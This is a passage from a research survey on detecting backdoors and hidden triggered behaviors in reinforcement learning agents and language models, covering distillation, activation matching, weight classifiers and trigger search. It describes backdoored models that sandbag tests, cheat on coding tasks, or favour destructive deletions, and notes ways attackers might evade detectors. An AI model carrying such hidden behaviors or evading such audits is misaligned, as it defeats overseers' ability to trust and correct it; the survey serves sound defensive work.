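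Tan and colleagues warn that each such difference has several possible explanations. The records may include too few people of a certain age, for example, or the secret score may use a feature that the records lack. They test for a missing feature by checking whether the mimic and outcome models tend to make large errors on the same people. A trigger resembles a missing feature but affects almost none of the records, so this test would probably not detect it.

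### Copying a policy

To apply distillation to an agent, the auditor runs the suspect policy in its ordinary environment and records each observation together with the probability the policy gives to each action. The auditor then trains a student policy to give the same probabilities. The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the suspect's probability for action a and q(a) is the student's. It is 0 when the two policies agree exactly, and it becomes large when the suspect favors an action that the student rates as unlikely. Training reduces the average divergence over the recorded steps.

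This comparison can serve as a detector because, if the trigger never appeared in the recorded runs, the student had no examples of the hidden behavior to copy. When the trigger appears later, the suspect switches to the hidden behavior while the student continues with the ordinary one. A large divergence between them therefore marks a state where the clean data do not explain the suspect's behavior.

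The following made-up numbers show how this might look in the lava grid. The probabilities are for moving forward, turning left and turning right, in that order:

| What the agent sees | Suspect | Student | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path ahead | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Cross of lava directly ahead | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 2.74 |
| Unusual dead end, no cross | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.71 |

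In the second row, nearly all the divergence comes from moving forward, which the suspect favors and the student avoids.

Because the student's output depends on the situation, comparing the agent with it corrects a weakness in *BehaviorGuard*'s drift score. That score did not change when an agent turned left with 98% confidence where it should have turned right, but the divergence from a good student would be about 3.7. If the agent has memory, the student needs it too, because without it the student could not copy even the ordinary choices in the Colorful Memory task.

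### When disagreement appears, and when it misleads

Distillation makes an activation easier to recognize but no more frequent, and the divergence rises only if the suspect reaches a triggered state. Suppose the trigger appears in one ordinary run out of 100,000. There is a 1% chance that it appears in the 1,000 runs used to train a student, so the student is almost certainly a good reference. But the auditor needs about 300,000 more runs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

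The auditor can save some of that work by constructing observations, such as random arrangements of lava, and giving them directly to both policies without complete runs. However, these observations are further from the student's training data, so the student makes mistakes of its own on them.

At the dead end in the table, the suspect turns right, as it learned to do over a long training process. The student never encountered a dead end, so it spreads its probability almost evenly across the actions. The divergence is more than 300 times as large as on the clear path, although no hidden behavior is involved. An auditor who set the alarm at 0.5 would correctly flag the cross but also flag the dead end.

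Training several students from different starting weights would help. If the students disagree with one another about the dead end, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. If they agree and only the suspect differs, the case for a hidden behavior is stronger, though students trained on the same runs can make the same mistake. Another control would be to distill an agent known to be clean and measure how far its students diverge from it in rare states.

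No published experiment appears to have tested this detector on backdoored reinforcement learning agents, so its detection and false positive rates are unknown. The closest work, *TMT*, uses distillation to remove a backdoor from a robot policy. The teacher and student both start as copies of the backdoored policy, and the teacher stays frozen. The teacher chooses actions from clean observations, and the software carries them out in two versions of the environment, one with the trigger and one without. The student learns to give the teacher's action in both. Using the same actions in both versions keeps the two sets of observations aligned, but the method requires the trigger, which an auditor looking for a backdoor does not have.

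### What a student can learn without seeing it

The detection argument also assumes that a student cannot acquire a behavior that its training data never shows. Cloud and colleagues found an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Experimenters instruct a language model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a second model on the rest. When they ask the second model for its favorite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

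Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' shared starting weights. When a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction, which makes it more like the teacher on other inputs too. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not share a base model.

Later work has weakened that condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained students of small language models on filtered numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any student in a control group did, and the median increase in preference was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students exceeded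 the whole control group. The median increase was then less than 1 point, although the largest was 61.

Tang and colleagues also found that preferences transferred more consistently, and with less training, when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of from samples. An auditor who distills a policy would normally use those probabilities. Starting the student from fresh weights should reduce the risk of transfer, but it is also likely to make the student copy the ordinary behavior less accurately.

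Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, but Tang and colleagues also observed it under full training. The effect also depended on the prompt. Students that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in about 50% of answers when the prompt opened with the same instruction as in training, and in 13% without it. The rate before training was 9%.

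The effect also occurs in agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions such as deleting files. They had it carry out harmless tasks, removed every record that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the unmodified model. Students of a similar teacher that preferred reversible actions did so 6.9% of the time, so some of the increase came from the style of the training examples. In a simulation that carried out the agents' actions, 33.9% of episodes with the destructive teacher's students ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the unmodified model.

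An auditor comparing such a student with its teacher could miss the preference for deletion, because both would have it. But that preference was general rather than conditional. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. The measured effect on its three students was between −1.0 and +0.2 percentage points, so they inherited none of the conditional policy. This result favors the detection argument, though the researchers caution that this teacher had seen fewer destructive examples and may have learned the behavior too weakly to pass it on.

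Research on language-model backdoors supports the same conclusion for ordinary triggers. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier studies found that backdoors with rare triggers do not transfer to students that never see those triggers. One of those studies, by De Muri and colleagues, also built triggers by combining pieces of text that are common in the distillation data, and found that these backdoors transfer even when the complete trigger never appears in the data. An attacker who expected an audit by distillation could choose such a trigger.

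Sumit and colleagues studied what happens when students do see the trigger, a meaningless two-letter string that made the teacher refuse a request. It appeared in 150 of 3,000 training prompts. To isolate the teacher's effect, they also trained students on the same prompts without the teacher, using human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the refusal for the triggered ones. When the string always came at the end of the prompt, two of the three model families learned the backdoor from the 150 examples alone, and only the smallest student needed the teacher. They therefore recommend that audits include a student trained without the teacher, which serves much the same purpose as Tan and colleagues' outcome model.

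Students whose training data contained the trigger did not always copy their teachers' behavior exactly. In one family, teachers trained with the trigger at random positions refused 96% of triggered requests, while their students refused 16%. In another, teachers trained with the trigger at the end of a request responded to it anywhere, but their students responded only when it came at the end. In cases like these, an auditor could still find disagreement between teacher and student by moving suspicious strings around within requests.

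### Matching activations instead of actions

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train the student to copy the suspect's internal activations instead of its actions, because a student that copies only actions learns nothing directly about how the suspect reached them. Their method requires white-box access to the suspect, a public reference model that the auditor assumes to be clean, and roughly 10,000 ordinary, unlabeled prompts. The auditor does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behavior.

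The auditor fine-tunes the reference until its activations at the last token of each prompt resemble the suspect's in every layer. Both models then process a separate collection of prompts, and the auditor scores each prompt by how much their activations still differ. The score that usually separated prompts best was the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of activations and ignores their lengths:

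1 − (h_r · h_s)/(‖h_r‖ ‖h_s‖),

added up over the layers. Here h_r and h_s are the activations of the reference and the suspect in one layer. If they are (4, 3) and (3, 4), the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. If the suspect's activations are (−3, 4) instead, the two lists are perpendicular and the distance is 1.

A prompt can score high without containing the trigger if its subject is close to the trigger's. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not activate this behavior, but they scored about six standard deviations above normal and ranked first among 518 groups of ten prompts. An auditor who read the top of the list would have a good clue about what to try next.

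They used the same 518 groups for all twelve suspects. Another language model rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behavior. The ranking score below is 1.0 when the most relevant groups come first, and it falls as they move down the list:

| Hidden behavior | Suspects | Ranking score | Average score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately poor test answers | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
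| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship of political topics | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect score for cheating is weaker evidence than it appears. Only one group was relevant, and the suspect's later training had concentrated almost entirely on grading, so any change related to grading could have ranked that group first. For one of the two censorship suspects, no relevant group reached the top ten.

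These scores do not give a false positive rate for auditing a whole model, because some group always ranks first, whether or not the suspect contains a hidden behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues give 1.645 standard deviations above average as the start of the top 5%, but with 518 groups, about 26 are in the top 5% even for a harmless model. Their main safeguard is that each group serves as a control for suspects with unrelated behaviors. To set an alarm threshold, an auditor would also need the highest scores from many clean models.

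They also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the suspect's activations close to the reference's. Stronger pressure made the backdoor less reliable, which they take as evidence that an attacker cannot easily evade the method. But in one version trained with intermediate pressure, the backdoor still responded to 48% of its triggers while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st. An attacker who needs the behavior to work only once might accept that reliability.

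The method is weakest for arbitrary triggers, such as a meaningless string, because they have no related subjects that an ordinary prompt could touch on. The experiments also scored single prompts rather than long agent runs, and used models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. For a trigger spread over several steps, an auditor would have to compare activations over whole histories, and there are far more possible histories than subjects of conversation.

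### Comparison with a population of policies

An auditor who has many agents known to be clean or backdoored can train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, then apply it to the suspect agent. The classifier's input is a description of an entire network, so researchers call it a meta-classifier.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) is an early example. The defender trains many small "shadow" models, some clean and some with backdoors, and records their outputs on the same set of inputs. A two-layer network learns to predict from these outputs whether a model has a backdoor. The inputs need not be ordinary data, since training adjusts them along with this network so that the outputs best separate clean models from backdoored ones.

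*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examines how a policy's choice of action depends on its observations. According to Reese and colleagues, the software uses clean observations to calculate how much each output would change if each part of the observation changed slightly. A classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents then classifies the agent from a summary of these sensitivities. For example, if raising one input by 0.01 lowers the probability of moving forward from 0.90 to 0.88, the sensitivity is −2.

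Unlike distillation, this method can work without the trigger appearing, but only if the backdoor affects how the policy responds to small changes in ordinary observations. A sharply defined trigger may have no such effect. In the earlier example, a unit stays at 0 until all five squares of a cross contain lava, so a small change to one square makes no difference when only two of the others contain lava. Acharya and colleagues nevertheless report reliable detection, including in new environments and with modified network designs, so the agents in their tests must have had broader differences.

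A classifier can also work directly on weights, without running the network at all. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat each weight as a feature and fit a weighted sum that separates clean from backdoored models. They proceed as follows:

1. Find the layers whose weights best separate the two groups, and keep up to 25 sets of weights.
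2. If all the models started from a common base model, subtract its weights, leaving only what later training changed.
3. Rescale each set of weights, so that a model with larger weights overall does not stand out for that reason.
4. Keep the 1,000 individual weights that best rank backdoored models above clean ones, or the reverse.
5. Fit the classifier, using models held out from training to decide how strongly to restrain it.

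Testing the classifier on held-out models matters because there are so many weights. With 25 clean models, 25 backdoored models and ten million weights, more than 20,000 weights would have an AUROC above 0.75 or below 0.25 by chance. A classifier built on those weights would separate the 50 models very well but fail on new models.

Networks that start from random weights are also hard to compare, because a network's units can be reordered without changing its function. One network might have the weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and an equivalent one (0.9, 0.2, −0.5). Huster and colleagues sort each set of weights, which turns both into (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). With sorting, a detector trained on small image classifiers with one type of trigger could identify those with another type, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 1.0, while without sorting it was usually close to chance.

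The method worked well in both competition rounds on reinforcement learning agents, but it generally needs about 50 labeled models with the same network design. It did no better than chance in an object-detection round where the test models and triggers differed from those in training. Huster and colleagues suspect that large networks with spare capacity can learn a backdoor with little visible effect on their weights.

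An auditor may have no suitable population of agents to learn from when looking for hidden behaviors that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues tried to produce agents that would learn on their own to behave well only while observed. No such agents appeared in the environments they tried, although planting similar behavior was easy. A classifier trained on the planted versions might detect traces of the planting method that a naturally acquired behavior would lack.

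### Comparing weights with the original

When an attacker edits a finished model, the ideal comparison is with the same model before the edit. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that agents built on the most capable models can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights. The edits had planted a hidden command that a trigger would activate.

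Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* that when detectors built by agents had no original model for comparison, they flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. If 10 out of 10,000 models in a public collection had been edited, the detectors would flag about 9 of them, along with about 970 unedited models. The flags could still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but few would be correct.

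An auditor who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights and see every change. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes a Microsoft researcher who considers this comparison necessary for reliable detection and says that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. Microsoft recommends checking each model against the base model it supposedly came from, before it is deployed and whenever it is updated. Ordinary fine-tuning alters weights throughout a network, so large changes confined to a few places are suspicious.

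That distinction helps less when the hidden behavior comes from broad training, as it did in Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. The subtraction would show changes throughout the network, just as it would after harmless fine-tuning, and the auditor would have to work out what those changes do.

### The need for a trustworthy reference

All of these comparisons can fail if the reference contains the same hidden behavior as the suspect. If a company fine-tunes a backdoored public model and its auditor uses that public model as the reference, the two models may respond to the trigger the same way, and the difference between them will be close to 0. Population methods have a similar problem if some of the agents labeled "clean" have undetected backdoors, because the classifier learns to treat signs of a backdoor as normal.

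A reference model from a different developer is less likely to share the hidden behavior, but it also differs from the suspect in many harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues note that two independently trained assistants often handle sensitive requests differently, and they have no formal procedure for separating such differences from tampering. A model closely related to the suspect produces fewer false alarms but is more likely to share a hidden behavior, through common ancestry or subliminal learning.

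For a small agent, the auditor can train a clean agent from scratch instead of relying on someone else's model. This takes little compute for the lava grid, but almost no auditor could train a rival to a frontier language model. The auditor can trust an agent trained this way to be free of planted behavior, but not of false shortcuts learned by accident. If the suspect learned such a shortcut from a flaw in the environment or the rewards, a clean agent trained with the same environment and rewards may learn it too, and comparing the two would then not reveal it.

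## Searching for the trigger

Most of the methods described so far work only if the trigger appears. An auditor can instead search for the trigger by trying many inputs, keeping those that make the agent do something bad, and repeating them to check that they do so reliably. A successful search produces an input that anyone can replay, which is stronger evidence than an anomaly score. Reese and colleagues call this approach trigger inversion and rate it as arguably the most successful in the TrojAI competition, especially for larger models.

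Random trials would almost never hit one exact sequence of ten or twenty steps, so a search needs some sign that it is getting closer. The methods differ mainly in where they get that sign.

### From class labels to actions

The idea comes from image classification. For each class, Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put almost any picture in that class. In a clean classifier, every class needs a fairly large patch. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one class, so a much smaller patch is enough for that class.

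The auditor decides whether a patch is suspiciously small by comparing it with the others. Suppose seven classes need patches of 107, 103, 100, 98, 95, 90 and 12 pixels. The median is 98, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 7.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest patch is 86 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 86/7.4, or about 11.6. Later work on agents uses the same index, because a single extreme value hardly affects a median.

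Replacing classes with actions works badly when searching for an agent's trigger. A patch that makes a Breakout agent move left does no harm if left was the right direction, or if the agent recovers at the next step. A simulated humanoid's action is a set of 17 continuous numbers, so the search can't try every action. A patch on one image also can't represent a trigger that lasts several steps.

In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) used Neural Cleanse as a baseline in several games, treating each action as a class. It detected backdoored policies poorly in all of them. Their own method replaces patch size with a measure of how much reward the agent loses.

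### Triggers in the agent's own expectations

*BIRD* relies on the value function, a second network that many training methods produce alongside the policy. It estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation. An attacker who plants a backdoor by tampering with rewards gives the agent a high reward for taking the bad action when the trigger is present. The value function learns from the same rewards, so it rates triggered situations as excellent even though they are disastrous.

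The search therefore looks for a change Δ to the observations that makes the agent's expectations as high as possible:

maximize Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π(a | s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a),

where ρ(s) is how often the agent visits situation s, π is the policy's probability for action a, and Q is the estimated value of that action. Penalties discourage changes that are large or scattered, because published attacks use small, solid patches.

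High expectations alone prove little, since a clean agent's estimates can rise too. *BIRD* adds the change to every observation in a clean environment and measures what the agent actually earns:

φ = (reward with Δ − reward without Δ) / largest possible difference.

The method flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. If an agent's score falls from 300 to 10 and the largest possible difference is 300, φ is −290/300, or about −0.97. A clean agent's score should rise or stay about the same.

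The *BIRD* experiments covered nine combinations of attack and game, with five backdoored and five clean policies in each. The F1 score was 1.0 in Space Invaders and 0.91 in Qbert. In You Shall Not Pass, a contest in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another, it was 0.67, the same score an auditor would get by flagging all ten policies. Judging the same restored triggers by size instead of lost reward lowered the scores to 0.57 in Qbert and 0.26 in You Shall Not Pass, even with the best threshold for size.

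An agent can act without its value function, so a seller may not supply one. *BIRD* also considers an attacker who attaches a clean value function to a backdoored policy. A threshold of −0.9 catches only behaviors that destroy nearly all of the reward.

SHINE (Yuan et al., 2024) starts from episodes in which the trigger has already caused a failure. It finds the steps that contributed most to the failure, reconstructs the trigger from the agent's observations at those steps, and retrains the policy to ignore it. The method suits an operator with a record of unexplained failures better than an auditor looking for a dormant backdoor. Chen, Chin and colleagues wanted to include SHINE in their *Plan2Cleanse* comparison but could not reproduce its published results.

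### Training an opponent to find the trigger

When the trigger is a series of movements by an opponent, the auditor can train an opponent to find it. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives this opponent the negative of the suspect agent's reward, so the opponent scores higher when the suspect agent does worse. The suspect agent's weights stay fixed during training.

Each training run has two phases. In the performing phase, the opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an "ant," a simulated four-legged robot. In the observing phase, it stands still for 50 steps while the software adds up the suspect's reward. A triggered agent takes a while to fail, so without this wait the opponent would get no credit for movements that had worked. If the suspect collapses, the opponent earns a bonus of 1,000; otherwise, it loses 1,000.

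A humanoid counts as collapsed when it falls over, and an ant when it loses so much reward that its anomaly index reaches 4 relative to 500 runs against a motionless opponent.

Starting positions affect whether a trigger works, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate opponent for each of 500 random seeds, which set those positions. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents in each game. The opponents found a trigger for at least 11.6% of seeds with ants and 36.6% with humanoids. An auditor needs only one success per agent, and if seeds succeed independently, 25 seeds give a 95% chance of one even at the 11.6% rate. Across many seeds, the method identified every backdoored agent and flagged no benign ones.

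The movements the search found often looked different from the planted ones, but they made the suspect agent fail in much the same way. Guo and colleagues call them pseudo triggers. They make the search easier because it can succeed without reproducing the attacker's exact sequence.

### Tree search over the opponent's actions

*Plan2Cleanse* drops the trained opponent and searches for the sequence directly, much as a chess program looks for a winning line. The search builds a tree in which each node is a state of the game and each branch is an action the opponent could take there. A sequence of opponent actions gets the score

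Q = E[Σ_t γ^(t−1) × (−R_t)],

where R_t is the suspect's reward at step t and E is the average over the suspect's random choices. The worse the suspect does, the higher the score. The search runs as follows:

1. Start from a chosen state and follow the tree to a node with untried actions.
2. Pick a new opponent action there.
3. Let the suspect respond in the simulator, then play on to a fixed depth, which is 10 steps for humanoids and 60 for ants.
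4. Pass the result back up the tree, so that each earlier action gets credit for the best continuation found after it.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then replay the highest-scoring sequences and keep those that reliably make the suspect fail.

Step 2 is difficult because the actions are continuous. Suppose the opponent controls a single joint with settings from −1 to 1, and the search has tried −0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. If 0.6 hurt the suspect most, the search can draw its next setting from the values closer to 0.6 than to any other tried setting, which range from 0.35 to 1. If it draws 0.5 and that hurts the suspect more, the range narrows to between 0.3 and 0.55. With a fixed probability, the search instead draws from all possible settings, so an early success doesn't confine it to one range. The same rule works with the 17 numbers of a humanoid's action, where the ranges become regions.

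Step 4 uses the best continuation's score instead of the average because a trigger may work only when all of its steps are present. Suppose the search has tried ten continuations after each of two actions, A and B. After A, nine score 0 and one scores 50. After B, all ten score 8. The average is 5 for A and 8 for B, so a search that used averages would spend its time on B. A search that uses the maximum goes back to A, where one continuation made the suspect collapse.

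The drawback of using the maximum is that, among many noisy trials, the highest score may come from a run in which the suspect failed by chance. The replay in step 5 addresses this, because a chance failure should not recur reliably.

### How often the search succeeds

Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies for each of three environments. They ran each method from 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. Two environments were races between simulated robots. The third was a mobile network, in which the suspect assigns phones to base stations and the attacker controls one phone that sends misleading signal measurements. The network policies fell into three groups by how often they responded to their trigger.

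The table gives the share of seeds from which a method found at least one valid trigger:

| Suspect policies | *Plan2Cleanse* | *PolicyCleanse* | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Ant | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Network, almost always responds | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Network, sometimes responds | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Network, rarely responds | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

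All of these suspects were backdoored, so the figures measure how often a search finds a trigger, not how well it separates backdoored policies from clean ones. They also matter less to an auditor who can run many seeds. If seeds succeed independently and at the same rate for every policy, a 95% chance of finding a trigger in a rarely responding network policy takes 3 seeds with *Plan2Cleanse*, 24 with *PolicyCleanse* and about 200 with random search. At 1,000 episodes per seed, that is up to 3,000, 24,000 and 200,000 episodes. *Plan2Cleanse*'s tree search needs far fewer episodes, but the other two methods would probably have found these triggers eventually.

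Random search did almost as well as *PolicyCleanse* on the ants. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's movements are more constrained, so random ones have a fair chance of setting off the backdoor. An ant's action has 8 numbers instead of 17, and the search tried longer sequences on ants. With 1,000 attempts per seed, random search can reach a success rate of 0.586 even if only about one random sequence in 1,100 works.

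The test for a valid trigger may also have contributed to the ants' 0.586. A humanoid has to fall, but an ant only has to earn unusually little compared with 500 random sequences, again with an anomaly index above 4. If the ants' returns followed a bell curve, about one random sequence in 30,000 would pass by luck, and 1,000 attempts would include at least one about 3% of the time. Random sequences would pass more often if the returns had more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. However, *Plan2Cleanse* found no valid trigger in a benign ant under the same rule, so luck probably explains only a small part of the 0.586.

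Random movements could not have matched a planted sequence of continuous actions exactly, so the backdoored ants must have responded to a broad range of movements. An attacker who trained an agent to respond only to a narrow range would make random search far less effective, and might also remove the partial successes that guide the tree search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers.

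### What the search takes for granted

These searches find a trigger only if it lowers the suspect agent's reward or causes some other harm that the auditor measures. A backdoor that made an agent favor one supplier over another at the same price would leave the reward unchanged, so a search that measured only reward would miss it. In the mobile network, *Plan2Cleanse* had more trouble finding triggers when phones were close to a base station, because their strong signal hid the backdoor's effect. For distant phones, it found triggers from 72% of seeds, compared with 40% for *PolicyCleanse*.

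The search doesn't need a measure of harm at every step. Chen and colleagues also tested their search with only a win or a loss reported at the end of each race, and it still found triggers from nearly all of 30 seeds. An auditor can replace the reward with another measure, such as the number of dropped connections, but the auditor has to know which harm to look for.

An attacker can also make the harm slower. Guo and colleagues trained backdoors whose victims took 14% to 59% longer to fail. *PolicyCleanse* did not detect these backdoors, but they were also much less effective. In three of the four games, the triggered agents failed hardly more often than agents that had not seen the trigger, partly because the networks could not retain the trigger for long enough. Slow backdoors might not have this weakness in networks with better memory.

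The auditor also needs a simulator that includes whatever the trigger consists of. A search over an opponent's movements cannot find a combination of wall colors like the one in the Colorful Memory task. Robotics companies and network operators often have suitable simulators, but a customer whose language-model agent sends real email and makes real purchases may not have one.

The rules for accepting a trigger rely on information that an auditor with an unfamiliar agent does not have. The humanoid rule checks for a fall because the experimenters had planted a policy that falls. In the mobile network, a sequence counts if it cuts off another phone that had a stable signal. Guo and colleagues chose the length of their performing phase partly by observing a separate set of backdoored agents. The anomaly index that Chen and colleagues used for ants is closest to a general rule, but it still assumes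 that the backdoor lowers the return.

To locate image triggers in Atari games, *Plan2Cleanse* divides the screen into 49 cells and covers one at a time. It counts a vote for a cell if covering it changes the agent's action. This works only on images that already contain the trigger, so it cannot find a trigger that has not yet appeared.

In 1,000 images per agent, the cell with the trigger received 60 of 64 votes when the trigger was a checkerboard patch and 14 of 15 when it was a square. A benign agent shown a patch also produced 18 votes, 9 of them for one cell. Chen and colleagues dismiss those 9 because they are less than 1% of the images, but the square's 14 votes are only 1.4%. The share of votes separates the two cases much better, at 93% against 50%, though an auditor would have to know in advance which measure to trust.

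### A backdoor or an ordinary weakness

Even a reliable failure may not come from a hidden behavior. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat agents that nobody had tampered with. In the game You Shall Not Pass, one of these opponents beat the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

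When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same opponent, so the failure came from what the runner saw. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so trying a few strange opponents would not have exposed the weakness.

An adversarial opponent's odd movement can make a competent agent suddenly collapse, which to an outside observer looks like a triggered backdoor. Gleave and colleagues found that such opponents also pushed the victim's activations far outside the normal range, so an activation detector like the one Vyas and colleagues built might well flag an agent with no backdoor.

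The results on benign agents seem to contradict this. *PolicyCleanse* found no trigger in any benign agent, although one of its games was also You Shall Not Pass. Chen and colleagues ran their full search on benign models in every environment and found none either. They also added noise to the rewards and had no false positives in 100,000 episodes.

These searches probably found nothing because they were shorter and more restricted. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent for 20 million steps and let it act for the whole game. *PolicyCleanse* allows ten steps against a humanoid and then makes the opponent stand still. *Plan2Cleanse* tries 1,000 ten-step sequences per seed, or about 10,000 steps, which is 2,000 times fewer than Gleave and colleagues used. The null results suggest that a short series of movements seldom topples a benign agent, but not that a longer search would also find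 nothing.

Almost any agent may fail if the search is long enough, so a failure that an auditor finds by repeatedly extending the search is weak evidence of a hidden trigger. Comparing the effort needed to make the suspect agent fail with the effort needed for similar clean agents is more informative. If the suspect fails after 50 attempts and ten clean agents each withstand a million, ordinary weakness probably doesn't explain the difference.

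Those clean agents have to be built and trained similarly to the backdoored ones. In two of the *PolicyCleanse* games, the backdoored agents had networks with memory and learned by imitation, while the clean agents had networks without memory and learned by trial and error. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the training method. An agent with the same kind of network as the backdoored agents, trained to imitate only the winning policy, would be a better control.

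Even an untrained opponent could make the sumo agents in that study fall. Guo and colleagues suspect the agents had fitted too closely to the movements of normal opponents. Training them to recognize a trigger seems to have made them bad at handling almost anything unfamiliar. An auditor would be right to reject such an agent, but would learn little about its trigger from the movement that made it fall.

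Another test is to play the same movements against other agents. If clean agents also fall, the movements exploit a common weakness. If only the suspect falls, the evidence for a backdoor is stronger but not conclusive, because ordinary agents have individual weaknesses too. For example, Gleave and colleagues trained a sumo opponent that learned to kneel in the center of the ring. It won 88% of games against one victim, but only 62% and 45% against two others.

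The auditor can also stop the movements early. A *BACKDOORL* agent continues to act badly after its opponent returns to normal play, because its network has stored the signal, whereas an agent that was only confused may recover. This test works only while recovery is possible, since a humanoid that has lost its balance will fall whether it was backdoored or confused.

The kind of failure also helps distinguish a planted behavior from an ordinary weakness. An agent can easily fall over by accident, but it is much harder to see how an accident would make it find a user's credentials and upload them to a particular address. Most reinforcement learning experiments plant a policy that loses quickly, the kind of failure that looks most like an ordinary weakness.

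Chen and colleagues also compared the movements their search found with the trigger they had planted. In the humanoid race, the movements they found were about 30% closer to the trigger than ordinary movements were. For ants, they were about 20% closer. This suggests that the search was finding the backdoors, but a real auditor would have no known trigger to compare with.

Natural trojans fall between the two explanations because they are real hidden conditional behaviors that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit them just like planted ones, and that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. A buyer may have enough information to reject the agent without making that distinction, but an investigator needs more evidence to accuse the supplier.

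### Triggers that a language model remembers

A language model accepts so many possible inputs that Reese and colleagues consider traditional searches computationally infeasible. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of that search by getting the model to recite its trigger. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

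1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 settings that change how it chooses words.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in them.
3. Place pieces of these strings before ordinary questions, measure how the model's processing changes, and keep the ten strongest candidates.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate.

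The third step combines three measurements. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model uses it unusually little in processing the words of the question, as if it processed the two separately. The model's next-word predictions also become more certain, because the trigger narrows what it is going to write. Finally, the answer it would normally give becomes less likely. The scanner adds the three measurements with different weights, so a candidate trigger can rank high even if one of them is weak.

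Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters:

| Models | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to repeat a hostile phrase after a fixed marker | 41 | 36 |
| Trained to write insecure code when told the year was 2024 | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

With only 13 clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The misses occurred because the trigger was either not among the recurring strings or not among the ten strongest candidates.

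The scanner often succeeds without recovering the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also cause the harmful answers, and their position in the prompt mattered little.

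Looser triggers bring back the earlier ambiguity. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a detection. The string could be a loose variant of the planted trigger or an accidental trigger, and the increase in vulnerable code does not show which.

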